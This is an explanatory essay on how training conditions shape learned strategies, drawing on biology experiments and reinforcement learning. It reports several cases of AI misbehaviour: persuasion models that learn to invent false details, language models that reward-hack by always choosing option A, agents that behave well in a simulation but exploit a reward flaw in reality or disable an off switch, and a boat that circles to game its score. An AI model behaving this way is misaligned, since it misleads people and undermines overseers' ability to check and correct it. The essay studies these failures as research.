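A language model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or news story. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 different people, who each chose the message they preferred. In one method, El and Zou trained the writer to imitate the winning messages. In the other, they also trained it to predict the reasons the simulated people gave. The writer had instructions to stay truthful. But the simulated people saw the messages without the facts behind them, so training did not penalize invented details that made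 a message more attractive.

The models became somewhat more persuasive. With the second method, their win rates against their untrained versions ranged from 50.5% for Qwen in sales to 57.5% for Qwen on social media. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). A third model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content.

| Share of messages flagged | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
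|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as made of soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. In another, a post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

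Percentages make some of these changes look larger than they are. El and Zou report a rise of almost 40% in misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches, but on a test set of 1,024 products this is an increase from about 9 misleading pitches to about 13. The rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 posts to about 49, is a stronger result. Llama's rate of disinformation in social media posts fell by more than a quarter. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, income and education, populism and misrepresentation rose again, but disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. It is also debatable whether populist rhetoric should count as harmful.

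The study shows that an audience that can't check claims may reward false ones. It doesn't test a race between rivals, because each model competed only with its own messages during training and the audience did not learn. Equilibrium theory suggests that if two equally good sellers both trained their models this way, each could end up back at a win rate of about 50%, but customers would still see the additional false claims. If only one seller gave up the training, it would lose customers, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Real customers who return misdescribed products would change the payoffs, and El and Zou suggest that people's outside knowledge might reduce the effect.

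### Agents that only react within a prompt

In the studies of fruit gathering, hide-and-seek and persuasion, training changed the agents' parameters according to how well they had done. In many systems of interacting language models, the parameters are fixed, and an agent's behaviour changes only when its *prompt*, the text it receives, changes. If someone tells such an agent that food is scarce, it may act differently at once, because it has learned from human writing and later training how to respond to a shortage. Its behaviour need not move towards what succeeds in its current environment. That happens only if the model works out a good strategy by itself or an outside process keeps the agents that do well.

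*TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, shows how much this distinction matters. The study placed 20 agents, all run by the same language model, on a 50-by-50 grid. Agents needed food for energy, lived for at most 100 steps, and could give energy to their neighbours or take it from them. They could also reproduce and leave notes for others to read and edit. Each of the eight versions of the world ran five times, for up to 3,000 steps.

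The agents were mostly cooperative. They shared energy, announced their plans and wrote guides to finding food, while deception and killing were rare. The researchers attribute this partly to language models being trained to be helpful before the agents enter the grid. In the main version, with scarce food, populations lasted 1,671 steps on average. With plentiful food, they lasted only 419 steps, and groups were more aggressive and defended territory more often.

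This looks like the opposite of what Leibo and colleagues found, but the comparison is weak because the version with plentiful food also gave agents a record of the previous 20 steps instead of one. A longer record shortened the populations' survival to 755 steps even when food was scarce, so abundance can't be the only cause. Aggression also wasn't always highest where food was plentiful. *TerraLingua* reports 0.093 instances per agent with abundant food, but 0.12 in a version with scarce food where agents could write notes but not read them. Another language model counted these instances from logs of what the agents did and wrote.

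Some selection did take place in this world. Each agent had personality traits in its prompt, such as agreeableness and dominance, and its offspring inherited them with small random changes. Traits that helped agents survive and reproduce could therefore spread. Notes could also spread when later agents copied and extended them. The population could thus be a learner in the sense used here, even though no agent's parameters changed.

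## What varies in training decides what is learned

Training pushes a learner to track a feature of its situation only if that feature varies and ignoring it reduces reward. The four-legged robot described earlier, for instance, learned to step higher on uneven ground, where a careless step could end the run, than on flat ground.

### When the ability to learn evolves

The same condition applies to learning itself. An animal can inherit a fixed preference or work out the best choice from experience. *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila* (Mery and Kawecki, 2004) summarises the usual view that variable environments favour learning and constant ones favour fixed responses. For learning to be favoured, experience must also be a good guide to which choice will work best next.

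A simple model separates the two conditions. Suppose a fruit fly can lay its eggs on food A or food B. A is better in a share f of generations (f ≥ 1/2), and B is better in the rest. The fly's early experience points to the better food with probability r. A fly that always chooses A is right with probability f, and one that follows its experience is right with probability r.

Combining the two doesn't help. When experience points to A, both rules choose A. When it points to B, experience is correct with probability (1 − f) × r and misleading with probability f × (1 − r). The fly should choose B if the first number is larger, which simplifies to

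r > f

| Generations in which A is better (f) | Reliability of experience (r) | Right if always choosing A | Right if following experience | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 90% | learning |
| 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% | learning |
| 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% | fixed preference |
| 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% | fixed preference |

In the third row the best choice changes in one generation out of five, yet a fly still does better by ignoring its experience. If learning also takes time or energy, r has to exceed f by enough to make up for the loss.

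The biologists Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens tested both conditions on real flies in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2009). They bred the flies for 30 generations, varying how fixed the best action was and how reliable experience was. In her doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), Dunlap reports that the two factors interacted to determine whether learning or non-learning evolved. This agrees with the model, in which learning should evolve in lines where experience is more reliable than the best action is fixed, and a fixed preference should evolve in lines where the reverse is true.

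A second experiment in the thesis shows that selection can also determine what animals learn about. It varied the reliability of smells and colours separately. After 40 generations, flies from environments with reliable smells learned better about smells than about colours, and flies from environments with reliable colours did the opposite.

The ability to learn can evolve quickly when it is an advantage. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies* (Mery and Kawecki, 2002), flies did best if they associated the bitter chemical quinine with one kind of food and still avoided that food hours later, after the quinine had been removed. They showed a marked ability to do this from about the 15th generation.

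The 2004 experiment complicates this account. In some of its fly lines, the same food was the right choice in every generation, but the flies could also learn from experience which food to avoid. Learning improved in these lines too. A likely reason is that selection acts on strategies that already exist in the population. If the flies' inherited preference is weak at first, a fly that learns will do better than its neighbours, even though a strong inherited preference would do better still. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, report that there are few direct tests of this kind and that the definition of "change" varies between models.

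### Context and memory in language models

Language models can similarly use either stored knowledge or recent evidence. A model can answer from associations stored in its parameters during training, which researchers call *in-weights learning*. It can also pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters, which they call *in-context learning*.

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) showed that the make-up of the training data affects which of these a model uses. The team trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to label handwritten characters. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their labels and then a ninth without one, which the model had to label. The training signal was the accuracy of this prediction, which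 plays the part of reward here.

In some sequences, called *bursty*, the ninth character had appeared three times among the first eight. The model could copy the label from the context or recall it from earlier training. In the other sequences, the characters were random, so the context rarely contained the answer.

The researchers tested each method separately. To test in-context learning, they used characters the model had never seen and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random, so the model could get the answer only from the context. To test in-weights learning, they used familiar characters with their usual labels and left the tested character out of the context.

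A higher share of bursty sequences strengthened in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Increasing the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600, while keeping the share of bursty sequences at 90%, had the same effect. Each character then appeared less often, so its label was harder to memorise. Chan and colleagues also gave some characters several possible labels but kept the label constant within each sequence, which further strengthened in-context learning. If a character has two equally likely labels, a model that relies on memory is right half the time, but a model that uses the label given in the context is right whenever the character appears there.

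When every character had a fixed label, however, memorising all the labels would have worked as well in bursty sequences as reading the context, and better in the others. The models still learned to use the context, probably because memorising 1,600 labels takes a long time and models that ignore the context make more errors until then. How much a feature helps a learner therefore depends on what the learner can already do without it. In some runs, the models lost part of their early tendency to use the context as their memory improved.

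Later researchers have studied this loss, which they call *transience*. One paper cited in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) attributes both the rise and the decline of in-context learning to "strategy coopetition", a mixture of cooperation and competition between strategies.

Large language models both memorise and learn from context, and Chan and colleagues found a condition under which their small models did too. In most of their experiments, all characters were equally common, but in some the frequencies followed *Zipf's law*, under which the second most common item appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Words in many languages roughly follow this pattern. Among 1,600 characters, the ten most common would then account for about 37% of appearances, compared with 0.6% if all were equally common. The models memorised the common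 characters, never memorised the rare ones, and kept a strong ability to learn from context. With a steeper distribution, in-context learning declined, as would be expected if characters the model hadn't memorised seldom appeared.

The learner's design also mattered. Recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time, did not develop in-context learning from the same data, even with a similar number of parameters.

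### A coin that never moved

A feature that never varies in training can also leave it unclear what a learner is aiming at. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a learner in a new situation competently pursues an aim that matched the intended one only in training. It differs from reward hacking because the learner then scores badly on the designer's own reward, and from incompetence because the learner still acts skilfully.

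The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on computer-generated levels whose layouts varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. An agent that ignored the obstacles would die, and the agents learned to avoid them even in levels they had never seen. But "go right" and "get the coin" earned exactly the same reward because the coin's position never varied.

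When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. The coin still had some effect on them, since they missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Agents trained with a randomly placed coin in just 2% of levels missed it far less often in the test, and raising that percentage reduced the misses further.

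The replicator equation suggests how such a small share can have a large effect. The last column applies it to a population with two types, one that goes right and one that goes for the coin. It shows how long the coin-seeking type would take to grow from 1% of the population to half, assuming that the other type hits the coin by accident in half of the levels where the coin has moved.

| Share of levels with a random coin | Average reward, "go right" | Average reward, "get the coin" | Generations needed |
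|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | it never grows |
| 2% | 9.9 | 10 | about 460 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 10 | about 90 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 10 | about 16 |

A 1% difference in reward is enough if training lasts a long time, but no amount of training helps when there is no difference. The real agents were single neural networks, so the number of generations is only an illustration.

"Go right" is also an observer's description, and other descriptions fit the same behaviour in training. The agents' training method used a *critic*, a part of the learner that estimates the return it can expect from each situation. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall at the end of the level, and a coin made no noticeable difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, it kept moving right in all 114 trials in which it got that far, even though the critic's estimate was highest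 just before the wall. The critic and the part of the learner that chooses actions had thus come to track different features, neither of which was the coin.

### Answers that were always in the same place

Language models can pick up similar shortcuts. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions with four options. They used reinforcement learning to train ten models from three families, once with the correct answer always at option A and once with its position shuffled. In both cases, the reward accurately scored the format and the chosen option but did not score the quality of the reasoning. The researchers then tested every model on 135 new questions with shuffled answers.

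After training with the position of the correct answer shuffled, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, answered about 67% of the test questions correctly and chose A 33% of the time. After training with the correct answer always at A, it chose A 99% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 26%, about what guessing would give. The accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B, a larger model, fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen models mostly kept a high accuracy, so size alone didn't determine which models learned the shortcut of choosing A.

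Mishra and colleagues write that solving the problem and choosing A earn identical reward in the biased training. That is exactly true only for a model that solves every problem. A model that solves 67% of them earns the reward for a correct answer 67% of the time if it relies on its own working, and 100% of the time if it chooses A. The fruit-fly rule applies here too, with f as the share of questions whose answer is at A and r as the reliability of the model's own working. If a wrong result is equally likely to point to any of the wrong options, the model should follow its working only if r is greater than f. Qwen2.5-1.5B would then gain from solving the problems only if more than a third of the answers were somewhere other than A, and Llama 3.1-8B only if more than 18% were. A 2% share of such exceptions had a large effect in CoinRun, but it might do little here unless the models first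 became better at mathematics. The strongest models had the least to gain from the shortcut, which may also help to explain why they resisted it.

The models that adopted this strategy could sometimes still solve the problems. Asked how much more one juice box cost than another, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated a difference of 2 dollars, which was option D, and then answered A. To count such cases, the researchers compared the last number in the model's reasoning with the correct answer. By this measure, Qwen2.5-3B reasoned correctly but chose a wrong option on 19% of the test questions, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did so on 29%. After shuffled training, the rates were close to zero.

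When a second language model judged the answers, the figures were much higher, at 66% and 43%. But it also flagged such mismatches in up to 31% of the answers from models with shuffled training, so the stricter count is safer. Both counts rise clearly for these two models.

The habit of choosing A also spread beyond mathematics. On 50 exam questions from other subjects, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time on average after the biased training, compared with 27% after shuffled training. The researchers also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. With killing as option A, it chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts. When they swapped the options, it never chose killing. The model had apparently learned to favor option A rather than violence, although this test used only one question.

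Mishra and colleagues tried to undo the change by training the biased models for another 200 steps on mathematics questions with shuffled answers. Qwen2.5-3B almost stopped contradicting its own reasoning, but Qwen2.5-1.5B still did so on 18% of questions by the numerical check. On the exam questions from other subjects, two of the three training runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time. When killing was option A, the same model chose it in 70% of attempts.

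The further training discouraged the models from choosing A in mathematics. It contained no questions from other subjects, so it did not discourage the habit there. "Solve every question" and "solve mathematics questions and choose A elsewhere" receive the same reward on such data, and a model that already has the habit starts closer to the second strategy.

### Training cases that separate two aims

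More variety in training can separate two aims only if they lead to different outcomes in at least one case. The thousands of possible layouts in CoinRun did not separate "go right" from "get the coin", because both led to the same place in every layout.

Varying the right feature may not be enough if the variation is too small. In a second game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. They then trained new agents with the cheese placed at random within larger and larger regions around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they still relied on its usual location until the region was quite large. When the region is small, going to the exact corner no longer works in every training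 maze, but going near the corner and looking for cheese there still does.

In another version, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. In training, following colour or shape had earned the same reward. More mazes with yellow lines would not have changed this, even with more varied walls and distances, but mazes that contained both objects and rewarded only one of them would have done so.

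The number of objects in an environment can matter as much as their position. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to collect keys and open chests, rewarding it only for opening chests. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the proportions were reversed, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed what it had already collected. To separate the aim of collecting keys from the aim of opening chests, training would have needed mazes with more keys than chests, where time spent on spare keys reduced the agent's reward.

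Random training levels may also leave out the rare cases where two aims conflict. If the aims conflict in one level out of 1,000, a training set of 500 random levels has a 61% chance of containing no such level. With 5,000 levels the chance falls below 1%, but the wrong aim still loses reward in only about five of them. A designer who suspects that a system will confuse two particular aims can make the levels where they conflict more common, as the researchers did with the coin. This doesn't help with confusions that nobody suspects, and some aims, such as doing a task well and pleasing the grader, may agree in every case that training can include.

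## Why a learner may miss the best strategy

A learner may settle on one strategy even when the rewards in training clearly favour another. This can happen because the learner has to build on what it already does, can evaluate only what it has tried, and may have a learning rule that does not use all of its experience.

### Local optima

A strategy is a *local optimum* if every small change to it lowers the return. A very different strategy might still earn more. Biologists picture this with an *adaptive landscape*, a map on which similar sets of genes lie close together and height represents fitness. Selection tends to push a population uphill. Blount, Lenski and Losos explain in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018) that every population on a smooth landscape with a single peak eventually reaches that peak. On a rugged landscape with several peaks, the outcome depends more on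 where a population starts.

The same thing can happen to a single learner. Suppose that it sets two switches, each to an old or a new position. Two old settings pay 1, two new ones pay 2, and a mixture pays nothing. If the learner chooses the new setting with probability x for the first switch and y for the second, its expected reward is

(1 − x)(1 − y) + 2xy

This reward changes with x at the rate 3y − 1. Using one switch's new setting more often therefore raises the reward only if the learner already uses the other switch's new setting more than a third of the time. Under the same rules, a policy-gradient learner that starts with both probabilities at 0.1 moves towards the old settings and ends up with a reward of 1, while one that starts with both at 0.4 ends up with 2.

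### Actions never tried

A learner also can't find out what reward an action gives without trying it. Suppose Q-learning starts with every estimate at zero and always takes the action with the highest estimate. If it first tries an action that gives a reward of 1, it will repeat that action forever and never discover another that gives 5. The usual remedy is *exploration*, in which the learner picks an action at random on a small share of steps, written ε (epsilon).

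Random exploration rarely finds long sequences of actions, even when it easily finds single ones. If a prize requires five particular moves in a row, with four moves to choose from each time, a learner that moves entirely at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it on each attempt. Now suppose the learner has already formed a habit of making a different move at each of the five steps, and picks a move at random only 10% of the time. Its chance of making the right move at each step is then 0.1 × 1/4, or 0.025, and its chance of making all five falls to about 1 in 100 million. Habits learned from an early reward can therefore keep the learner from finding a larger one.

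### Citrate and the order of mutations

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve identical populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* to study how repeatable evolution is. Every day, his laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh medium, where it goes through about 6.6 generations. The laboratory also freezes a sample every 500 generations. The frozen bacteria stay alive, so researchers can restart a population from many points in its history. The medium contains a little glucose and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't take up when oxygen is present.

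The twelve populations have evolved alike in many ways. Blount, Lenski and Losos report that all of them have higher fitness, faster growth and larger cells than their ancestor, and that mutations have often accumulated in the same genes. But by about 31,500 generations, some bacteria in one population could make limited use of citrate, and soon after 33,000 generations, descendants that used it well became the majority. Blount (2011) recounts in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* that a colleague noticed an unusually cloudy flask in January 2003. The researchers suspected contamination and restarted the population from a sample frozen at generation 33,000, but the restarted population also turned cloudy within three weeks.

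Citrate use may have required only a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any population at any time, or it may have depended on earlier mutations that this population happened to accumulate. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these explanations by replaying evolution from ancestors frozen at different times. Bacteria from every period should be equally likely to evolve citrate use if only one rare mutation was needed, but later bacteria should do so more often if earlier mutations mattered.

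The researchers restarted the population with bacteria from 16 points in its history. Citrate use evolved again only in populations restarted from generation 20,000 or later. In larger tests, Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples from the first 15,000 generations. Something in the population's history had made citrate use easier to evolve, even though the rules of its environment had not changed.

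The first step towards citrate use is a mutation that switches on a citrate transporter when oxygen is present. To investigate what had changed, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, inserted an equivalent of this mutation into bacteria from different periods and measured its effect on fitness.

| Source of the bacteria | Effect on fitness | 95% confidence interval |
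|---|---|---|
| ancestor and two early samples | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| generation 29,000 onwards | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

The mutation was probably slightly useful at the start, but other mutations improved growth on glucose much more. Suppose a citrate mutant with a 1% advantage and a glucose mutant with a 10% advantage each start as 1 cell in 10,000. Under the rule for population shares given earlier, only about 4 cells in 100 million are citrate mutants after 200 generations. The laboratory transfers about 5 million cells a day, so by then the citrate mutant has probably died out.

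By generation 10,000, the population had acquired other mutations that made the first step harmful, so the bacteria would have had to become less fit before they could use citrate fully. Later mutations removed the harm, and by generation 29,000, progress on glucose had slowed so much that a gain of about 2% was among the best available. The first citrate users could then survive long enough to acquire a second mutation, which let them use citrate fully.

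Replays of another of the twelve populations showed a similar effect of history. One group of bacteria had lower fitness than its rivals early on but eventually displaced them, because it was more likely to acquire large beneficial mutations. The strategy that performs better at one moment may therefore have less potential for later improvement.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute that citrate use depended on rare earlier mutations. They grew another strain, K-12, with citrate as the only source of carbon and obtained citrate users within 12 to 100 generations. When they kept the glucose but transferred the bacteria weekly instead of daily, citrate users appeared after one or two transfers. Lenski's strain has a defective gene and needs an extra mutation to make up for it. They argue that if Lenski had used K-12,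 all twelve populations would probably have begun to use citrate quickly.

These experiments show that the founding strain and the transfer schedule matter a great deal, but those factors don't explain the replays. The early and late samples both came from the strain with the defective gene, yet only the late ones evolved citrate use. Leon and colleagues reconcile the results by suggesting that if bacteria starve for days next to unused citrate, the first step toward using it should benefit them whatever other mutations they carry, and rivals that grow faster on glucose no longer have an advantage. How much history matters can depend on a rule of the environment, in this case the time between transfers.

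### The same lizards on four islands

Caribbean lizards of the genus *Anolis* have produced much more repetition, over a far longer time. *Contingency and determinism in replicated adaptive radiations of Island Lizards* (Losos, Jackman and colleagues, 1998) compared the species on the four islands of the Greater Antilles. Losos and colleagues reasoned that if accidents of history dominate evolution, the results should differ between islands even when the starting conditions are similar. But each island had the same set of habitat specialists. The lizards' family tree indicates that these specialists evolved separately on each island, rather than evolving once and then spreading.

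Mahler, Ingram and colleagues (2013) later found in *Exceptional Convergence on the Macroevolutionary Landscape in Island Lizard Radiations* that the *Anolis* lizards of the four islands had converged as whole communities. They also found that the available area affected how readily lineages discovered new peaks in the adaptive landscape, so even among these lizards, a good strategy was easier to find in some places than in others.

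The *Anolis* lizards also began with much in common, including ancestors and ways of growing. Day geckos of the genus *Phelsuma* spread over islands in the Indian Ocean that seem to offer similar opportunities, but Blount notes that they evolved different forms from the *Anolis* lizards and divide up their habitats differently. Small differences between the islands may have contributed. More distant relatives can differ even more when they solve the same problem. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of wood, but the woodpecker uses its beak and long tongue, while the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long finger. Biologists also can't easily say how common convergence is, because they rarely know how many lineages met the same conditions and didn't converge.

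The lizard evidence supports the view that an environment can determine the outcome quite closely when learners start out alike and can improve in small steps that each bring a benefit. In field experiments, for example, lizards evolved shorter limbs when they had to live on narrow perches, and limb length can change a little at a time. The citrate experiment shows that the outcome is much less certain when an early step is harmful or brings too little benefit to survive competition. Even when learners repeatedly settle on the same strategy, it may not be the best one because, as Blount points out, a shared history may limit them all to the same few outcomes.

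New rules can also largely erase the effects of history. After 2,000 generations on glucose, bacteria from Lenski's twelve populations varied greatly in how well they grew on another sugar, maltose. After 1,000 generations on maltose, their fitness had become much more similar. A strategy that depends on earlier events may still be predictable if those events nearly always happen. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* describes both strong repetition and frequent contingency (mutations whose benefit depends on earlier ones).

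### Two learning rules at the cliff

Two learners can learn different strategies if their learning rules differ, even if both try every action often. In the earlier example, an agent could take 4 steps along a cliff or 8 steps over safe ground, with a reward of −1 per step. In this version, the ground is firm, so the agent falls only if it steps off the edge. On each cliff step, it can walk on, which gives a reward of −1, or step off, which gives a reward of −51 and ends the trip. It takes the action with the higher estimated value, except on 10% of steps, when it picks one of the two at random. It therefore steps off on 5% of cliff steps.

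After an agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and reaches state s′, Q-learning makes this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Another common method, *SARSA*, uses this one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the step size, and in SARSA a′ is the action the agent takes next. SARSA is named after the items its rule uses: state, action, reward, state, action. The rules differ only in the term that follows γ. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, and SARSA uses the value of the next action taken, even if that action was chosen at random.

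Suppose the agent walks on and has one cliff step left, where walking on is worth −1 and stepping off is worth −51. With γ at 1, Q-learning always adds the reward of −1 to the better of these values and gets −2. SARSA gets −2 95% of the time and −52 the other 5%, for an average of −4.5. Repeating the calculation for the whole route gives the following long-run values.

| Share of random steps (ε) | Short route, Q-learning | Short route, SARSA | Long route, both | Route SARSA prefers |
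|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −4 | −5.91 | −8 | short |
| 4% | −4 | −7.76 | −8 | short |
| 10% | −4 | −12.98 | −8 | long |

With 10% random steps, Q-learning still learns to take the short route, even though the agent falls on 18.5% of those trips and gets an average return of −12.98. SARSA learns to take the long route and gets −8. But if the random steps stop after training, the Q-learning agent gets −4 and the SARSA agent still gets −8. SARSA's strategy is therefore better only if the random steps continue.

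Designers often reduce ε as training goes on. Once ε falls below about 4.2%, the short route becomes the better one for SARSA too. SARSA will switch if it still tries that route often enough to learn this.

### When something overrides the learner's actions

A random slip, a human supervisor, a safety filter or a damaged motor can make a learner execute a different action from the one its strategy favours. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the Markov decision process to include such changes. They added a rule that gives the probability of each executed action, which can depend on the learner's whole strategy as well as the current state. They then worked out how different learning methods respond in the long run.

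Q-learning's value estimates don't account for overrides. It updates the value of the action that was executed, so if a supervisor forces the learner to stop, it updates the value of stopping rather than that of the action the learner would have taken. It estimates future reward by assuming the learner will take the best next action, even if the supervisor would block it. With enough exploration, Q-learning converges to the strategy that would be optimal without overrides. But adding random steps doesn't guarantee enough exploration, because the supervisor may block those steps too.

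SARSA has two possible versions here. *Virtual SARSA* draws the next action a′ from the learner's own strategy and, like Q-learning, ignores overrides. *Empirical SARSA* uses the next action that is actually executed, so it takes into account later overrides but not one at the current step. As a result, it may avoid situations in which a supervisor is likely to intervene. Under some override rules, the equations for Empirical SARSA have no solution, so it has nothing to converge to.

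*Evolution strategies*, a third approach, try variations of a whole strategy and move towards those that collect more reward, without estimating the value of single actions. Their objective is the total reward, so it includes the effect of every override.

Virtual SARSA learns the value of the strategy it is following and still ignores overrides. This contradicts earlier researchers' suggestion that whether a method ignores overrides depends on whether it learns the value of its own strategy, as SARSA does, or of a different one, as Q-learning does. The convergence proofs cover versions of Q-learning and SARSA that store a separate value for each state and action. Large neural networks don't, so the results may not carry over to them exactly.

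Langlois and Everitt tested the theory in a small environment where a learner chooses between a real task and a simulation of it. In 10% of cases, it gets the opposite of what it chose. Completing the task gives a reward of 2 in reality and 0 in the simulation, and exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 1 more in either place. If the learner enters the real task, a supervisor checks whether its strategy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If so, the supervisor aborts the task and the learner gets a reward of −3.

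All 100 training runs of each method led to the strategies in this table. The average rewards follow from the rules, and the last row gives an honest strategy for comparison.

| Method | Place chosen | In the simulation | In the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual SARSA | real task | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
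| Evolution strategies | real task | completes | exploits | 2.7 |
| None (honest strategy) | real task | completes | completes | 1.8 |

Only evolution strategies found the best strategy under these rules, which was to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Q-learning and virtual SARSA kept trying to exploit the flaw and getting caught. These results contradict the common assumption that reinforcement learning always produces behaviour that maximises reward. Langlois and Everitt nevertheless consider Q-learning and virtual SARSA arguably the most preferable of these methods, because their open attempts show the supervisor that the reward has a flaw.

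Ignoring overrides can also be harmful. In another test, a supervisor could stop an agent from moving unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In a third test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but random moves then often replaced its own, making its goal harder to reach. Q-learning and virtual SARSA left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical SARSA and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

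A designer can get the desired behaviour in both tests by changing what the learner records. If Q-learning records the move it chose after drinking, instead of the random move that replaced it, the whisky's effect becomes part of the transition rule and the agent learns to avoid drinking. The designer can still treat the supervisor's interventions as overrides, so the agent has no reason to disable the switch. This method works only if an override depends on what the learner would do in its current state, so it would not work for the supervisor with the simulation, who checks what the learner would do somewhere else.

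## Strategies the rules allow but the designer did not intend

When a learner finds the best strategy, it may be one the designer never had in mind. A learner's reward depends on the rules as the software applies them, which can differ from the rules the designer meant to set. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 cases of surprising behaviour in AI systems, many of them from the researchers involved. They trace reward hacking to two sources.

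Some unintended strategies come from a flawed reward, which encourages something other than what the designer wants. In a 2021 competition, researchers trained agents to play NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must retrieve an amulet from the bottom. Agents almost never manage this, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score, which also counts the monsters they kill. Many high-scoring agents stayed in the upper levels and killed monsters.

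The other source is an environment that leaves out a limit. The hide-and-seek world described earlier had no outer edge in its first version, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers then enclosed the arena and penalised agents for leaving it, which changed both the environment and the reward. As Dharna and colleagues point out, rewards and limits define a task together, so the two sources are hard to separate cleanly.

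### A boat that never finishes

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, human players try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a learner that found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

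Suppose that in a simplified boat race, finishing takes 40 steps and earns 100 points, and three targets in a lagoon are worth 10 points each. A boat that circles the lagoon hits all three every 20 steps, and they reappear in time for its next lap. Circling earns 1.5 points per step on average, so it scores more than finishing once an *episode* (one run of the game) lasts longer than about 67 steps.

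| Length of episode | Finishing at once | Circling, targets reappear | Circling, targets don't reappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| 60 steps | 100 | 90 | 30 |
| 80 steps | 100 | 120 | 30 |
| 200 steps | 100 | 300 | 30 |

The rewards are the same in every column: 100 for finishing and 10 for each target. The columns differ only in the transition rule, which determines whether a target comes back. The rewards alone therefore don't determine whether the boat should race or circle.

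In a 200-step episode with reappearing targets, the boat does best by circling for 160 steps and then finishing, for a total of 340 points. A larger prize for finishing wouldn't prevent this, because the boat can still collect the prize at the last moment. A penalty of 2 points per step would prevent it, because each lap would then lose 10 points, while finishing at once would still gain 20. If the targets never came back, the boat would gain nothing from a second lap, so it would finish even with the original rewards.

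DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best strategy, much as the progress bonus did in the earlier bicycle example.

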